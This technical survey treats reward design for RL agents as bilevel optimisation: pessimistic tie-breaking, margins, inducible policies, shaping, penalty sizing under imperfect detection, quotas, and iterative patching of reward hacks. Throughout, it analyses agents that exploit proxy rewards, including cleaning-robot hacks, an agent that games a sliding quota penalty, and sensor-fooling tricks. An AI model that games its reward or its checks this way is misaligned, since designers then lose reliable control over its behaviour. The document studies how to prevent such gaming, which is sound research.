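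The failure depends on the designer's cost for x itself. If she cares only about behaviour, and the agent has finitely many states and actions, the best responses to any reward make up one corner, edge or flat face of the solid of occupancy measures. The solid has finitely many of these, so the pessimistic value can take only finitely many levels, and some available x reaches the highest. For the cleaning robot, if penalties cost the designer nothing, penalties of 4.1, 3.1 and 2.1 are as good as 5, 5 and 5.

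Suppose each point of penalty reduces the designer's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because heavier penalties need closer monitoring. Penalties of 4.01, 3.01 and 2.01 give her 9.097, and penalties of 4.001, 3.001 and 2.001 give her 9.0997. She can come as close as she likes to 9.1 but never reach it, because at exactly 4, 3 and 2 her worst case drops to −8.9.

A missing optimum of this kind matters little in practice, since she can stop at 9.09 and lose almost nothing. She is much worse off with the strict budget of 9, where a pessimistic solution exists but is 15 points below the optimistic one.

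### Changing what the agent can do

Salas also proves that pessimistic solutions exist for a family of linear problems. Reward design falls outside this family, even though the return is linear in the visits, because the theorem requires the follower to minimise a linear function of y, such as the sum of cᵢyᵢ, whose coefficients do not depend on x. The leader's choice may affect only the linear constraints on y, and the set of permitted pairs of x and y must be compact. Under these conditions, the follower's best responses never appear suddenly at a limit.

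In reward design, by contrast, the constraints on the occupancy measure stay fixed, and x enters the agent's objective through r + x. Salas warns about this case. His counterexample can be rewritten so that all the constraints and the leader's cost are linear, but the follower's objective still contains the term xy, and the pessimistic problem still has no solution.

The theorem does cover a designer who restricts the agent's behavior instead of changing its reward. Suppose she caps the agent's discounted number of visits to a forbidden state at x. The cap is a linear constraint on the occupancy measure, and the agent's objective stays fixed. If she chooses x from a bounded range that includes its endpoints, and every cap in that range leaves the agent at least one permitted policy, then some cap is best for her even if the agent breaks ties against her. To use this result, she must be able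 to enforce the cap, whereas a penalty relies on the agent's own interest in avoiding it.

### An agent that is not exact

One remedy for the missing optimum is to assume that the agent may settle for any policy whose return is within ε of the best, and to design for the worst of these. In the counterexample, let p be the size of the penalty. Doing y units of the behaviour reduces the agent's return by py, so the agent may do as much as ε/p, up to the maximum of 1. When p is at least ε, the designer's worst-case loss is p + ε/p, which is smallest when p is the square root of ε, so a best penalty now exists. With ε = 0.01, the best penalty is 0.1, well above zero. The agent may still do 0.1 units, for a total loss of 0.2. A penalty of 0.01 would be worse than no penalty, since the agent might ignore it and the designer's loss would be 1.01 instead of 1.

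Salas proves a general result of this kind for followers whose objective is strictly convex, meaning curved everywhere. The conclusion also holds for a linear return, which is not strictly convex. If a policy falls short of the best return by the full tolerance ε, mixing it with a small amount of an exact best response brings the shortfall slightly below ε. The mixture then stays within the tolerance when the reward changes slightly. Every acceptable policy therefore has acceptable neighbours under nearby rewards, which was the condition that failed before.

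Solving this version and then letting ε shrink to zero does not solve the original problem, because the best penalty, the square root of ε, also shrinks to zero, and at zero the exact agent may misbehave fully. Benchouk and colleagues' relaxation method solves a sequence of slightly loosened problems, but its convergence proof assumes that the designer's worst-case cost does not jump in this way. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, warn that several approximations in the literature may lead to points that are not pessimistic solutions, or are at best optimistic ones. A designer is better off choosing a tolerance that she believes describes her agent and keeping it fixed.

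Regularising the agent's objective removes ties. Suppose the agent in the counterexample either engages in the behaviour or doesn't, and maximises its expected reward plus τ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how random the choice is. With a penalty of p, it misbehaves with probability 1/(1 + e^(p/τ)). Each penalty gives exactly one probability, which changes smoothly with p, so the optimistic and pessimistic values agree and the optimistic existence theorem covers both. For τ = 0.01, the best penalty is about 0.046. The agent then misbehaves about 1% of the time, and the designer's total cost is about 0.056. Some misbehaviour remains because raising the penalty further would add more to her total cost than the reduction in misbehaviour would save.

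### Leaving a margin

Wu and colleagues still assume that the agent best-responds exactly, and they look for rewards away from the boundaries where policies tie. The designer places nonnegative bonuses on certain states within a total budget and earns 1 for each visit to those states, discounted over time. An allocation of bonuses is an interior-point allocation if, for some c > 0, the same policy remains a best response under every change to the bonuses that totals at most c. The largest such c is the allocation's margin. If the policy also gives the designer the highest optimistic value, the allocation is an optimal interior-point allocation.

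With such an allocation, she gets that value however the agent breaks ties. Suppose the agent were indifferent between the policy she wants and one that gives her less. The worse policy must visit the bonus states less often, because those visits are all she values. If she cut every bonus by the same tiny amount, the better policy would lose more return than the worse one and would no longer be a best response. But at an interior-point allocation, the policy she wants remains a best response after any tiny change, so such a tie can't exist.

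Interior-point allocations exist exactly when the designer can reach her best optimistic value without spending the whole budget. If some budget is left over, she can spread it evenly over all the bonuses, which tips the agent towards the tied policies she prefers, those that visit the states with bonuses most. Conversely, if an allocation has a margin, she can trim one of its bonuses slightly without changing the agent's behaviour, so she doesn't need the whole budget. In the first grid, a budget of exactly 1 allows no interior-point allocation, while with a budget of 1.5 any bonus above 1 and up to 1.5 works. Wu and colleagues also prove that if some allocation reaches the optimum no matter how the agent breaks ties, an optimal interior-point allocation exists.

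A margin also protects the designer if she is wrong about how the agent sees the bonuses. As long as the errors add up to less than c, her utility stays at the optimum. On the attack graph, the allocation with the largest margin put 2.667 and 1.333 on the two decoys, with a margin of 1.333. It used the full budget of 4, because any spare budget was used to widen the margin. The standard solver put 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other. This allocation could also give the designer a utility of 0.655, but without the guarantee that the first one provides.

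For an agent that adds randomness with weight τ, Wu and colleagues prove that the designer gets at least

[1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ))] × (her optimal utility against an exact agent).

Here |A| is the number of actions, and b is the gap in return between the agent's best responses and the best deterministic policy that is not a best response. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The guarantee weakens as the noise grows, as the gap shrinks, and as the agent looks further ahead.

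The bound is conservative. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the bracket is about 1 − 27.7τ/b, so the designer needs a gap of about 277τ to guarantee 90% of her optimum. If the gap is below 27.7τ, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. In the experiments, interior-point allocations did much better than the bound guarantees at low noise. The table gives the defender's utility on the attack graph, where the optimum against an exact attacker is 0.655.

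| Noise τ | Best allocation if τ is known | Interior-point allocation | Standard solver's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.620 | 0.583 | 0.407 |
| 0.01 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.446 |
| 0.00001 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.500 |

At higher noise, a margin cannot replace knowing the agent's noise level. On the ten-by-ten grid with τ = 0.1, a defender who knew the noise level could get 0.194, while the interior-point allocation yielded about 0.001.

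A designer who writes the agent's entire reward can widen the gap b just by multiplying every reward by 100, provided τ stays the same. This doesn't break an exact tie, because equal returns remain equal after the multiplication.

These results depend on the designer valuing exactly the states that can carry a bonus, which isn't the case in the third grid. Every bonus strictly between 0 and 1 in that grid is an optimal interior-point allocation, yet the designer's worst case is 0. For more general utilities, Wu and colleagues require a margin over the whole table of rewards, which has one entry for each state and action, including entries the designer can't change. Such a margin leaves the agent with a single pattern of visits as its best response. It is still an open question when the designer can achieve such a margin.

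### Writing the worst case as one problem

Other work tackles the pessimistic problem directly. The problem has three levels, because the designer chooses x, an imagined adversary then picks the policy that is worst for her, and that policy must be optimal for the agent. Pujara and Sinha wrote that it has no straightforward conversion into a single-level optimization problem. Stein and Zemkoho have since found a conversion for a broad class of problems that includes reward design, where the return is linear and x enters the follower's objective.

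In reward design, their construction amounts to choosing a reward together with a proof that it works. Suppose the designer can find a number w, zero or larger, and a number k such that for every policy

designer's utility ≥ w × agent's return + k.

An agent that plays a best response obtains the highest available return. Her utility is then at least w times that return plus k, whichever best response the agent chooses. She can look for x, w and k at the same time and maximise this guaranteed amount. In a task with many steps, a number ν(s) for each state replaces k, and the inequality becomes a check on every state s and action a:

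u(s, a) ≥ w[r(s, a) + x(s, a)] + ν(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ν(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Multiplying each line by the visits m(s, a) and adding them up gives the designer's total utility on the left. On the right, the flow equations for visits reduce the ν terms to the average of ν over starting states, which takes the place of k.

For the cleaning robot with penalties of 4.1, 3.1 and 2.1, cleaning earns 6 and each hack earns 5.9. Setting w = 180 and k = −1,070 guarantees the designer 180 × 6 − 1,070 = 10. The inequality holds with equality for hack D, because 180 × 5.9 − 1,070 = −8. With penalties of 10 on each hack, w = 2.5 is enough. As the penalties approach the tie at 4, 3 and 2, the gap d between the rewards for cleaning and hacking shrinks, and the proof requires w to be at least 18/d, which grows without limit. At the tie, no value of w guarantees more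 than −8.

Stein and Zemkoho's own example behaves the same way. When the pessimistic problem has no solution, neither does the reformulation, and the multiplier w grows without bound as the other variables approach the unattained optimum. The reformulation makes the worst case easier to compute but does not create a best reward where none existed. In their preliminary experiments, algorithms based on it could outperform existing methods. The products of w and x still make the problem nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck at a choice that is only locally best. Under the assumptions of their analysis, the usual second-order test for a local optimum also fails at every candidate point.

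### The best available reward

A best reward can still give the designer a poor outcome, because an existence theorem compares the designer's options only with each other. If X contains only the original reward, a best x exists, and it changes nothing. With a penalty budget of 9, the robot example has a pessimistic solution, but the robot still cheats and the designer gets −5. In Wu and colleagues' six-by-six grid, the defender could allocate 4 units to decoys, and each real target was worth only 1 to the attacker. Even so, the defender's optimal utility was only 0.433 out of a possible 1.

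When the best option in X is poor, the designer has to widen X, and a larger budget doesn't always do that. In the third grid, no bonus on the permitted square raises her worst case above 0. If she could also reward the square she cares about, any positive bonus there would make every best response pass through it, and her worst case would rise to 1.

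## Which behaviours a reward or penalty can induce

If even the best permitted reward gives the designer a poor result, she needs to know which policies the permitted rewards can induce. A policy is inducible if some change x in X makes it a best response. The optimistic bilevel program then amounts to choosing the inducible policy the designer most prefers.

This definition is easy to satisfy. If the leader may set every reward to zero, all policies earn the same, so all of them are inducible. The leader usually wants a policy to be strictly inducible, meaning that some permitted change makes it the follower's only best response.

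### The rewards that suit one policy

In the corridor, suppose the designer pays a bonus b for each step from the left cell to the middle and charges a penalty p for each step back. Under these rewards, heading right is worth 0.857 + 0.976b from the left cell. An agent in the middle can enter the right cell and earn 1, or step back, pay p and continue from the left cell at a discount of 0.9. Heading right is therefore a best response as long as

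0.878b − p ≤ 0.229.

Every pair of bonus b and penalty p on one side of a straight line induces the policy. With no penalty, the bonus can be at most 0.26. With a bonus of 0.5, a penalty of 0.21 is enough, less than half of the 0.5 that the earlier patch subtracted.

The same reasoning works for any target policy π in a task with finitely many states and actions. Let V(s) be the return from state s for an agent that follows π. For a fixed π,

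V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + x(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

which is linear in x and V together. The policy is the only best response if every other action a in every state falls short by some margin ε above zero:

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + x(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + ε.

These conditions are also linear, so the designer can add her limits on x and find the smallest change that satisfies everything by solving a linear program. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives this program for a teacher who can only add rewards to states. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the approach to targets that specify only part of the policy.

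*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) uses a similar linear program to find a reward under which the target actions are better than the alternatives by a margin, even for an agent that looks less far ahead. On a standard small grid, a random search found rewards that worked for an agent with a discount factor of about 0.55. The linear program found one that worked with a discount factor of effectively zero, so an agent that considered only its next reward would choose the target actions.

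All this is easy only because the designer specifies which policy to induce. A task with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies. Zhang and Parkes showed that finding the policy that serves her best within a budget is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist.

### The cheapest bonus

Ben-Porat and colleagues call a policy "B-implementable" if bonuses totalling at most B can make it a best response for the agent. In their example of paths through a small graph, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to it, so a path worth 7 to it is 1-implementable but not ½-implementable. A budget of 1 therefore raises the designer's payoff from 2 to 3.5. She can't induce the path that would give her 5, because it is worth 6 to the agent and a bonus of 1 raises that only to 7.

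The minimal implementation of a policy is the bonus function with the smallest total that makes the policy a best response. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that every implementable policy has one. For the path worth 7 to the agent, it is a single bonus of 1, which raises the agent's total to 8, the same as it earned on its original path with no bonus. The two paths are then tied, and the designer needs a little extra budget to break the tie.

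A designer has to give an effective bonus every time the agent does what the designer wants, but never has to impose an effective penalty. Zhang and Parkes rule out punishments, so their teacher can't use this advantage.

### Announcing a rule instead of a move

Control theorists studied inducement around 1980 in "reverse" games, where the leader announces a rule that depends on what the follower does. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives a small example. The leader picks a number u, the follower picks a number v, and each wants to minimise their own cost. The leader's cost is (v − 5)² + u², so her ideal is u = 0 and v = 5. The follower's cost is u² + v² − uv.

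If the leader commits to a fixed u, the follower's best response is v = u/2. The leader's best fixed choice is u = 2, which gives v = 1 and a leader's cost of 20. If she instead announces the rule u = 2v − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3v² − 30v + 100, which is smallest at v = 5. The rule then sets u to 0, and the leader's cost is 0. Control theorists call a problem incentive-controllable if the leader can always get her ideal outcome with such a rule.

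Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981) argue in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* that a follower may not believe a threat to severely punish anything except the desired action, because carrying out the punishment may also hurt the leader. The rule in the example has this weakness. If the follower picks v = 0 anyway, the rule obliges the leader to play u = −10, which costs her 125, when backing down to u = 0 would cost her only 25.

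In reward design, the threat of a penalty is mostly credible, because subtracting points during training takes almost no effort and the training code applies the penalty whether or not the designer would still want to. She is limited instead by what the penalty can depend on.

### Behaviour out of reach

A designer who can freely set the reward for every combination of state and action can induce any single deterministic policy. She can give 1 whenever the agent takes the action she wants in its current state and 0 otherwise. But to write that reward she has to know the right action in every state, in which case she has little need to train the agent.

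If the designer can reward only states, however, she cannot always make the behaviour she wants the agent's only best response. Zhang and Parkes give the example of two states in which the agent can either stay or move to the other. No reward on states can make staying in both the only best response, because staying in the first state beats moving only if the first is worth more than the second, and staying in the second requires the opposite. A designer faces this limit when her sensor detects where a robot is but not what it has just done.

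A randomised policy is never the only best response either. Its visits are a weighted average of the visits of deterministic policies, so its return is the same weighted average of their returns, and at least one of those policies has a return at least as high. This is why no fixed reward per room could make the patrolling robot split its time evenly.

Suppose a designer wants each of several policies to be a best response and every other policy to do worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some sets of policies, no reward that depends only on the present state and action achieves this. An example is a robot that cleans a hall and then a kitchen, using a mop or a vacuum cleaner in each, when the designer accepts any plan that uses each tool once.

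| Hall | Kitchen | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | Vacuum | Yes | a + d |
| Vacuum | Mop | Yes | b + c |
| Mop | Mop | No | a + c |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | No | b + d |

Here a and b are the rewards for mopping and vacuuming the hall, and c and d are the discounted rewards for mopping and vacuuming the kitchen. The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable plans earn the same amount, the unacceptable plans earn that amount on average, so at least one of them earns at least that much. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

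A designer who only wants a good outcome can often ignore this limit by choosing one of the acceptable plans and rewarding it. The limit matters when she wants to forbid a combination of actions but permit each one separately. Suppose an office agent may read a confidential file for one task, or email an outsider for another, but must not do both. Let f be the value to the agent of reading and e the value of emailing, after any penalties. If each is worth doing separately, f and e are both positive, so doing both earns the agent f + e, which is more than either alone. Any penalty on reading or emailing that is big enough to prevent the combination therefore also prevents one of the permitted tasks.

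The designer can fix this by making the reward depend on past events. If the state records whether the agent has read the file, the designer can penalise only emailing after reading. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways of writing objectives. It finds that reward machines, which base the reward on a small memory of past events, can rank the XOR plans correctly, but ordinary rewards can't, even with a regularisation term.

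Abel and colleagues also measured how often no reward fits a set of acceptable policies. They drew 200 random sets for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Real designers don't choose their goals at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. Their algorithm, which is more useful, compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it by one action, and either returns a reward that works or reports that none exists.

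Even when a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who isn't sure which environment her agent will operate in may therefore be unable to specify a task that she could specify for any one of them.

No reward can induce some other goals, because they concern more than what the agent actually does. In Abel and colleagues' simplest example, two policies differ only in a state the agent never enters, so no reward can make one better than the other from the starting state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as interchangeable because they produce the same outcomes. A designer may still care about the difference if something could later put the agent in that state.

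Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also consider instructions about what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". They show that ordinary rewards typically can't express these. Their test is stricter than inducement because it requires the reward to rank all policies in the designer's order. They use it because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward's ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

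### Changes that alter nothing

Some changes to a reward have no effect on any best response. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced the best-known family, potential-based shaping, in 1999, in what Wu and colleagues describe as early work on modifying rewards without changing the optimal policies. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole run, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

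Shaping can replace the corridor bonus with one that still gives the agent an early signal of progress but doesn't reward shuttling. If the middle cell has a potential of 0.556 and the others 0, the agent gets 0.5 for stepping from left to middle, as before, but loses 0.556 whenever it leaves the middle in either direction and 0.056 whenever an attempt to leave fails. From the left cell, heading right is worth 0.857, the same as with no bonus, and shuttling is worth exactly 0.

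The same arithmetic can cancel a penalty. Suppose a designer gives a reward of −9 for entering a forbidden state, and another part of her reward function gives +10 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that enters and leaves one step later loses 9 and gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the penalty has no effect.

Adding the same amount to every reward is a special case of shaping if the task never ends. If the task can end, it changes the agent's incentives. In the corridor without a bonus, adding more than about 0.11 to the reward for every step makes it best never to reach the right cell, because the agent stops receiving the added reward once it arrives.

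### How large a penalty must be

Suppose misbehaviour earns an agent an extra return G, and a detector catches it with probability q, triggering a penalty P. The penalty deters an agent that maximises its expected return only if qP exceeds G, so P must exceed G/q. The cleaning robot's hack B earns 4 more than cleaning, so if a camera catches it one time in four, the penalty must be more than 16.

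Delay raises the minimum penalty. A penalty that arrives d steps later is discounted by a factor of γᵈ, so P must exceed G/(qγᵈ). False alarms also raise the minimum. If the camera also flags proper cleaning with probability f, the expected penalties for the two behaviours differ by only (q − f)P, so P must exceed G/(q − f).

| How the designer catches hack B | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
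| Every time, at once | 4 |
| One time in four | 16 |
| One time in four, and the robot also forfeits its 10 points | 6 |
| One time in four, ten steps later, γ = 0.99 | 17.7 |
| One time in four, ten steps later, γ = 0.9 | 45.9 |
| One time in four, with false alarms on 5% of proper cleaning | 20 |

False alarms can also limit how large a penalty the designer can use. Suppose the robot can stay in its dock for a reward of 5.5, and the camera raises a false alarm on 5% of proper cleaning. A penalty above 10 then makes cleaning worth less than 5.5, so the robot prefers the dock. But the robot prefers cleaning to the hack only if the penalty is above 20. No penalty makes cleaning better than both the dock and the hack, so the designer can't induce cleaning until she improves the camera or makes docking less attractive.

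Shutting the robot down can replace a penalty or undermine it. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 6 for cleaning at each step, with γ = 0.9, and loses all future rewards if the camera catches it. Those future rewards are worth 54, so a one-in-four chance of losing them lowers its expected return by 13.5, which is more than the hack gains. But some designers give the agent a small penalty at every step so that it works faster. With a penalty of 1 per step and no other reward, the robot's future rewards are worth −9, so being shut down is equivalent to a reward of 9.

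For a forbidden state, a designer may want a penalty large enough to work whatever the other rewards are. Suppose those rewards always lie between 0 and R. Suppose also that any risky action leads to the forbidden state within d steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. The agent's return after a risky action is then at most R/(1 − γ) − qγᵈP, and a policy that never takes a risk earns at least 0. So the agent avoids the state wherever it can if

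P > R / [(1 − γ)qγᵈ].

In a task with finitely many states and actions, q is always above zero for some d, so a finite penalty is enough. The bound may be far larger than necessary. With R = 10, γ = 0.9, q = 0.25 and an immediate penalty, it is 400, but a penalty of 16 is enough to deter hack B. The bound grows without limit as q approaches 0 or γ approaches 1.

A penalty large enough to guarantee avoidance may also be larger than the designer wants. If a delivery robot earns 10 on a short route with a 1% chance of breaking something and 8 on a safe route, a penalty above 200 for breakage makes it take the safe route. But if the designer's actual loss from a breakage is 50, she would prefer the short route, which is worth 9.5 to her on average. Conversely, ordinary penalties can be too mild for a cautious designer. Abel and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with a goal worth 1 and a fire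 worth −1, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. They wanted it to steer away from the fire even if it then had to rely on slips to make progress. The usual reward led to slightly different behaviour, while a reward from their algorithm produced exactly the behaviour they wanted.

For a regularised agent there is no sharp threshold. If it chooses between cleaning and hack B with an entropy weight of τ, keeping the hack's probability below δ requires

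P > [G + τ ln((1 − δ)/δ)] / q.

With τ = 1 and δ = 1%, the penalty must be above 34.4, about twice the 16 that deters an exact agent.

### Bans and quotas

Some designers want to reduce a behaviour without eliminating it. Suppose a support agent earns a reward of 1 each time it passes a question to a human, and each handover uses one unit of staff time. The staff have time for half the questions. If that limit is a hard constraint, the best policy hands over exactly half.

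If the designer replaces the constraint with a penalty of λ per handover, each handover is worth 1 − λ to the agent. The agent hands over every question if λ is below 1 and none if λ is above 1. If λ is 1, every policy earns the same, including the one the designer wants and the one that overwhelms the staff. So no value of λ makes the agent stop at half.

The policies that never take a forbidden action form a face of the polytope of occupancy measures. A penalty can enforce a ban because, if it is large enough, the agent's optimal policies all lie on that face. A quota cuts through the interior of the polytope, and the best point on the cut is usually not a corner of the original polytope. No linear reward can make such a point the only optimum.

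Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about rankings. They consider a designer who ranks policies that miss a threshold by how close they come, and policies that meet it by their reward. A single reward function reproduces this ranking only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or none does. They prove more generally that one reward can represent several objectives only if the designer ranks policies as a weighted sum of those objectives would. A designer who puts safety strictly first doesn't rank policies this way. With a penalty of 400, raising the chance of an accident by 0.001 lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.4, so the agent would accept the extra risk for a gain of 0.5.

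A designer can enforce a quota by varying the penalty λ for each handover and including it in the state that the agent sees. Suppose λ starts at 0.95, rises by 0.1 after every handover and falls by 0.1 after every question the agent answers itself. An agent that responds to the current penalty hands over the first question, since 0.95 is below 1. The penalty rises to 1.05, so the agent answers the next question, and the penalty falls back to 0.95. The agent hands over exactly half of the questions, which no fixed penalty would have induced.

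An agent that looks ahead could exploit the rule by answering five questions in a row, which lowers the handover penalty to 0.45, and then handing over the next five. It would earn 1.75 over those ten questions, compared with 0.25 if it alternated. The quota would still hold on average, because the penalty can return to its starting value only if the agent hands over as many questions as it answers. But staff would get their work in bursts, so a designer who also cares about timing has to include it in the reward.

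Regularisation is another way to meet a quota. If the agent's objective includes τ times the entropy of its choice, it hands over each question with probability 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)). At λ = 1 it hands over exactly half the questions on average, and this is now its only best response. For a quota of 30%, the designer sets λ to 1 + 0.85τ. She has to know the agent well, because a small change in λ can shift the share of handovers a lot. With τ = 0.1, lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 raises the share from 50% to 73%, and with τ = 0.01, lowering it to 0.99 does the same.

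## Patching one behaviour at a time

Choosing penalties is straightforward for a designer who has a complete list of the behaviours she wants to prevent. A designer who patches has no such list. She can penalise only what she has already seen the agent do, so she works in a loop:

1. Train the agent until it reaches a best response to the current reward.
2. Watch what it does, and stop if that is acceptable.
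3. If it isn't, add a penalty for that behaviour and return to step 1.

This loop is an instance of constraint generation, a standard method for optimization problems with too many constraints to list.

### Patching as constraint generation

Let V(π) be the return of policy π under the original reward, and let g be the highest V(π) of any acceptable policy. Suppose the penalties never touch acceptable policies. The designer then needs penalties such that, for every unacceptable policy π,

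V(π) − (expected penalty on π) < g.

There is one constraint for each unacceptable policy, and even a small task can have trillions of policies.

Constraint generation starts with few or none of the constraints. A solver finds the best solution to this reduced problem, looks for a constraint that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. When no violated constraint remains, the solution satisfies all of them, including those the solver never added. Route-planning software often works this way. To find the shortest tour of 50 cities, a program has to rule out "tours" made of several separate loops, which takes hundreds of trillions of constraints. The program adds only the constraints that its draft solutions violate, and it usually needs very few.

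Patching uses training to find the hacks, so the designer doesn't have to imagine them. The agent's best response is the policy with the highest return after penalties. As long as some unacceptable policy still beats g, training finds the one that violates its constraint by the most. Hacks therefore appear in order of their return after penalties, highest first.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Software can check a route for separate loops mechanically, but the designer has to recognise unacceptable behaviour herself. A solver also finds a violated constraint whenever one exists, while a training run can miss a hack that a longer run would find. The designer then stops patching too early and can't tell this from the agent's behaviour.

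### Counting the rounds

Let H be the set of unacceptable policies with V(π) ≥ g. A patch covers a policy in H if it lowers the policy's return below g. The penalty must therefore exceed V(π) − g, the policy's advantage over acceptable behaviour. A smaller penalty only postpones the problem.

Patching succeeds exactly when the patches cover all of H. If one policy in H is left uncovered, it earns at least as much as the best acceptable policy, so the agent may choose it. Once all of H is covered, every unacceptable policy earns less than g, the reward of the best acceptable policy, so every best response is acceptable. Unacceptable policies that score below g never need a patch, however harmful they would be. For the cleaning robot, g is 6, so the robot would never choose a hack that scores 5.

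In each round the designer sees a member of H that no earlier patch covers, so she has to write a patch she has not written before. The number of rounds therefore can't exceed the number of different patches she might write. It also can't be less than the minimum number of patches needed to cover H.

Suppose a robot can break vases of 20 colours in 5 rooms, one vase at a time, and each of these accidents scores higher than careful work. If the designer patches one combination of colour and room per round, removing the behaviour takes 100 rounds. Patching one colour per round takes 20, and one patch against breaking any vase is enough, though the robot and its options are the same in each case. In a task with 20 states and 5 actions, a designer who penalises combinations of state and action needs at most 100 rounds, provided that every policy that avoids the bad combinations is acceptable.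 This condition fails when an agent may read a file or email an outsider but not both.

With infinitely many policies, the loop may never end. Suppose the robot has an endless series of hacks, with the *k*th worth 6 + 4/*k*, so the first is worth 10 and the second 8. After 100 patches, the best remaining hack is worth 6.04, which is still slightly more than cleaning. The robot's score has fallen, but the designer's utility hasn't improved.

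Finitely many patches are enough if each one is broader. Suppose six features, each between 0 and 1, describe a behaviour, and each patch covers a cube 0.1 wide around the behaviour the designer saw. If H fills the whole space, she needs at least a million patches. This is a numerical version of the original argument's condition that the domain be rich.

A broad patch may also penalise acceptable behaviour. If a patch takes 1 point from proper cleaning, g falls from 6 to 5, and every hack worth between 5 and 6 enters H. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) applies a corresponding rule to coding tasks, where the reward depends on passing a set of tests. A new test counts as a repair only if the reference solution passes it and the exploit fails it.

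### When the agent gains new options

The count assumes a fixed set of policies. A more capable agent can carry out policies that a less capable one could not, which may change both g and H.

Suppose the designer has patched B, C and D, and the robot cleans for a reward of 6. If it becomes able to perform a new hack worth 7, that hack is in H and unpatched, so the loop starts again. If the robot instead learns a faster way of cleaning worth 12, g rises to 12. B, C and D then drop out of H, since none is worth more than 10, and the designer could remove all three patches. New abilities restart the patching only when they raise the proxy reward for unacceptable behaviour more than for acceptable behaviour.

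According to the original argument against patching, patches that work for one agent are likely to become incomplete for a more capable one in rich domains. There is some evidence of this in small domains too. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments, including a traffic system, with agents of different capacity. Some of the proxies led to sudden changes in behaviour as capacity grew. If the shift is that abrupt, the previous agent's good behaviour gives a designer little warning that her patches are about to become incomplete.

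### Patches that make things worse

Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot knows about hacks B and C but not D. The table shows each step as she goes through the loop, with each penalty large enough to deter the hack it targets. It also includes a bonus for comparison.

| Change to the reward | Robot's best response | Robot's return | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hack B | 10 | −5 |
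| Penalty on B | Hack C | 9 | −5 |
| Penalties on B and C | Hack D | 8 | −8 |
| Penalties on B, C and D | Proper cleaning | 6 | 10 |
| Bonus of 5 for proper cleaning | Proper cleaning | 11 | 10 |

Her first patch achieves nothing, and her second loses her 3 points. A patch moves the agent to the policy with the next-highest proxy reward, and among unacceptable policies, proxy reward may be unrelated to harm. If she can't detect D and can only use penalties, her best choice is not to penalize B or C.

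Constraint generation has the same property. Its intermediate solutions violate constraints, sometimes badly, and only the solution from the last round comes with a guarantee. This does no damage in route planning, because drivers use only the final routes. A developer can protect herself in the same way by releasing the agent only after the loop has ended. But if she misses a new hack, she may think the loop has ended when it hasn't.

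Suppose that after patching B and C she notices D with probability p, and then patches it too. Her expected utility is 10p − 8(1 − p). If p is above 1/6, this is better than the −5 she gets without patching, so patching B and C can be worthwhile even if she might miss D. If D gave her −100 instead of −8, p would have to be above 0.86.

### Bonuses and approved lists

The bonus in the table raises g from 6 to 11, which leaves H empty, and it would also deter any undiscovered hack worth less than 11. The designer only has to recognise proper cleaning to write the bonus, whereas writing penalties requires her to recognise every hack in H.

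The bonus fails in two ways. A hack worth more than 11 still earns more than cleaning, though a larger bonus would fix that. A hack that the sensor counts as cleaning is a worse problem, because it earns the bonus too. If driving around with the brushes off is such a hack and earns 7 without the bonus, it earns 12 with it, while real cleaning earns 11. The gap is 1 whatever the size of the bonus. A larger bonus can help if the sensor only sometimes counts the hack as cleaning. If it detects real cleaning 95% of the time and counts hack B as cleaning half the time, the bonus has to exceed 4/(0.95 − 0.5), or about 8.9, for cleaning to earn more on average.

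In tasks with many steps, a bonus can also keep the agent from finishing, as the corridor bonus did. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent with an instrumental goal, which is only useful as a step towards something else, and a terminal goal that pays a large reward M. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, the agent can earn M/20 on every step by staying there. If M is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while pursuing the terminal goal earns about 0.1 per step on average. It is therefore safer to attach a bonus to a finished result than to a step towards it.

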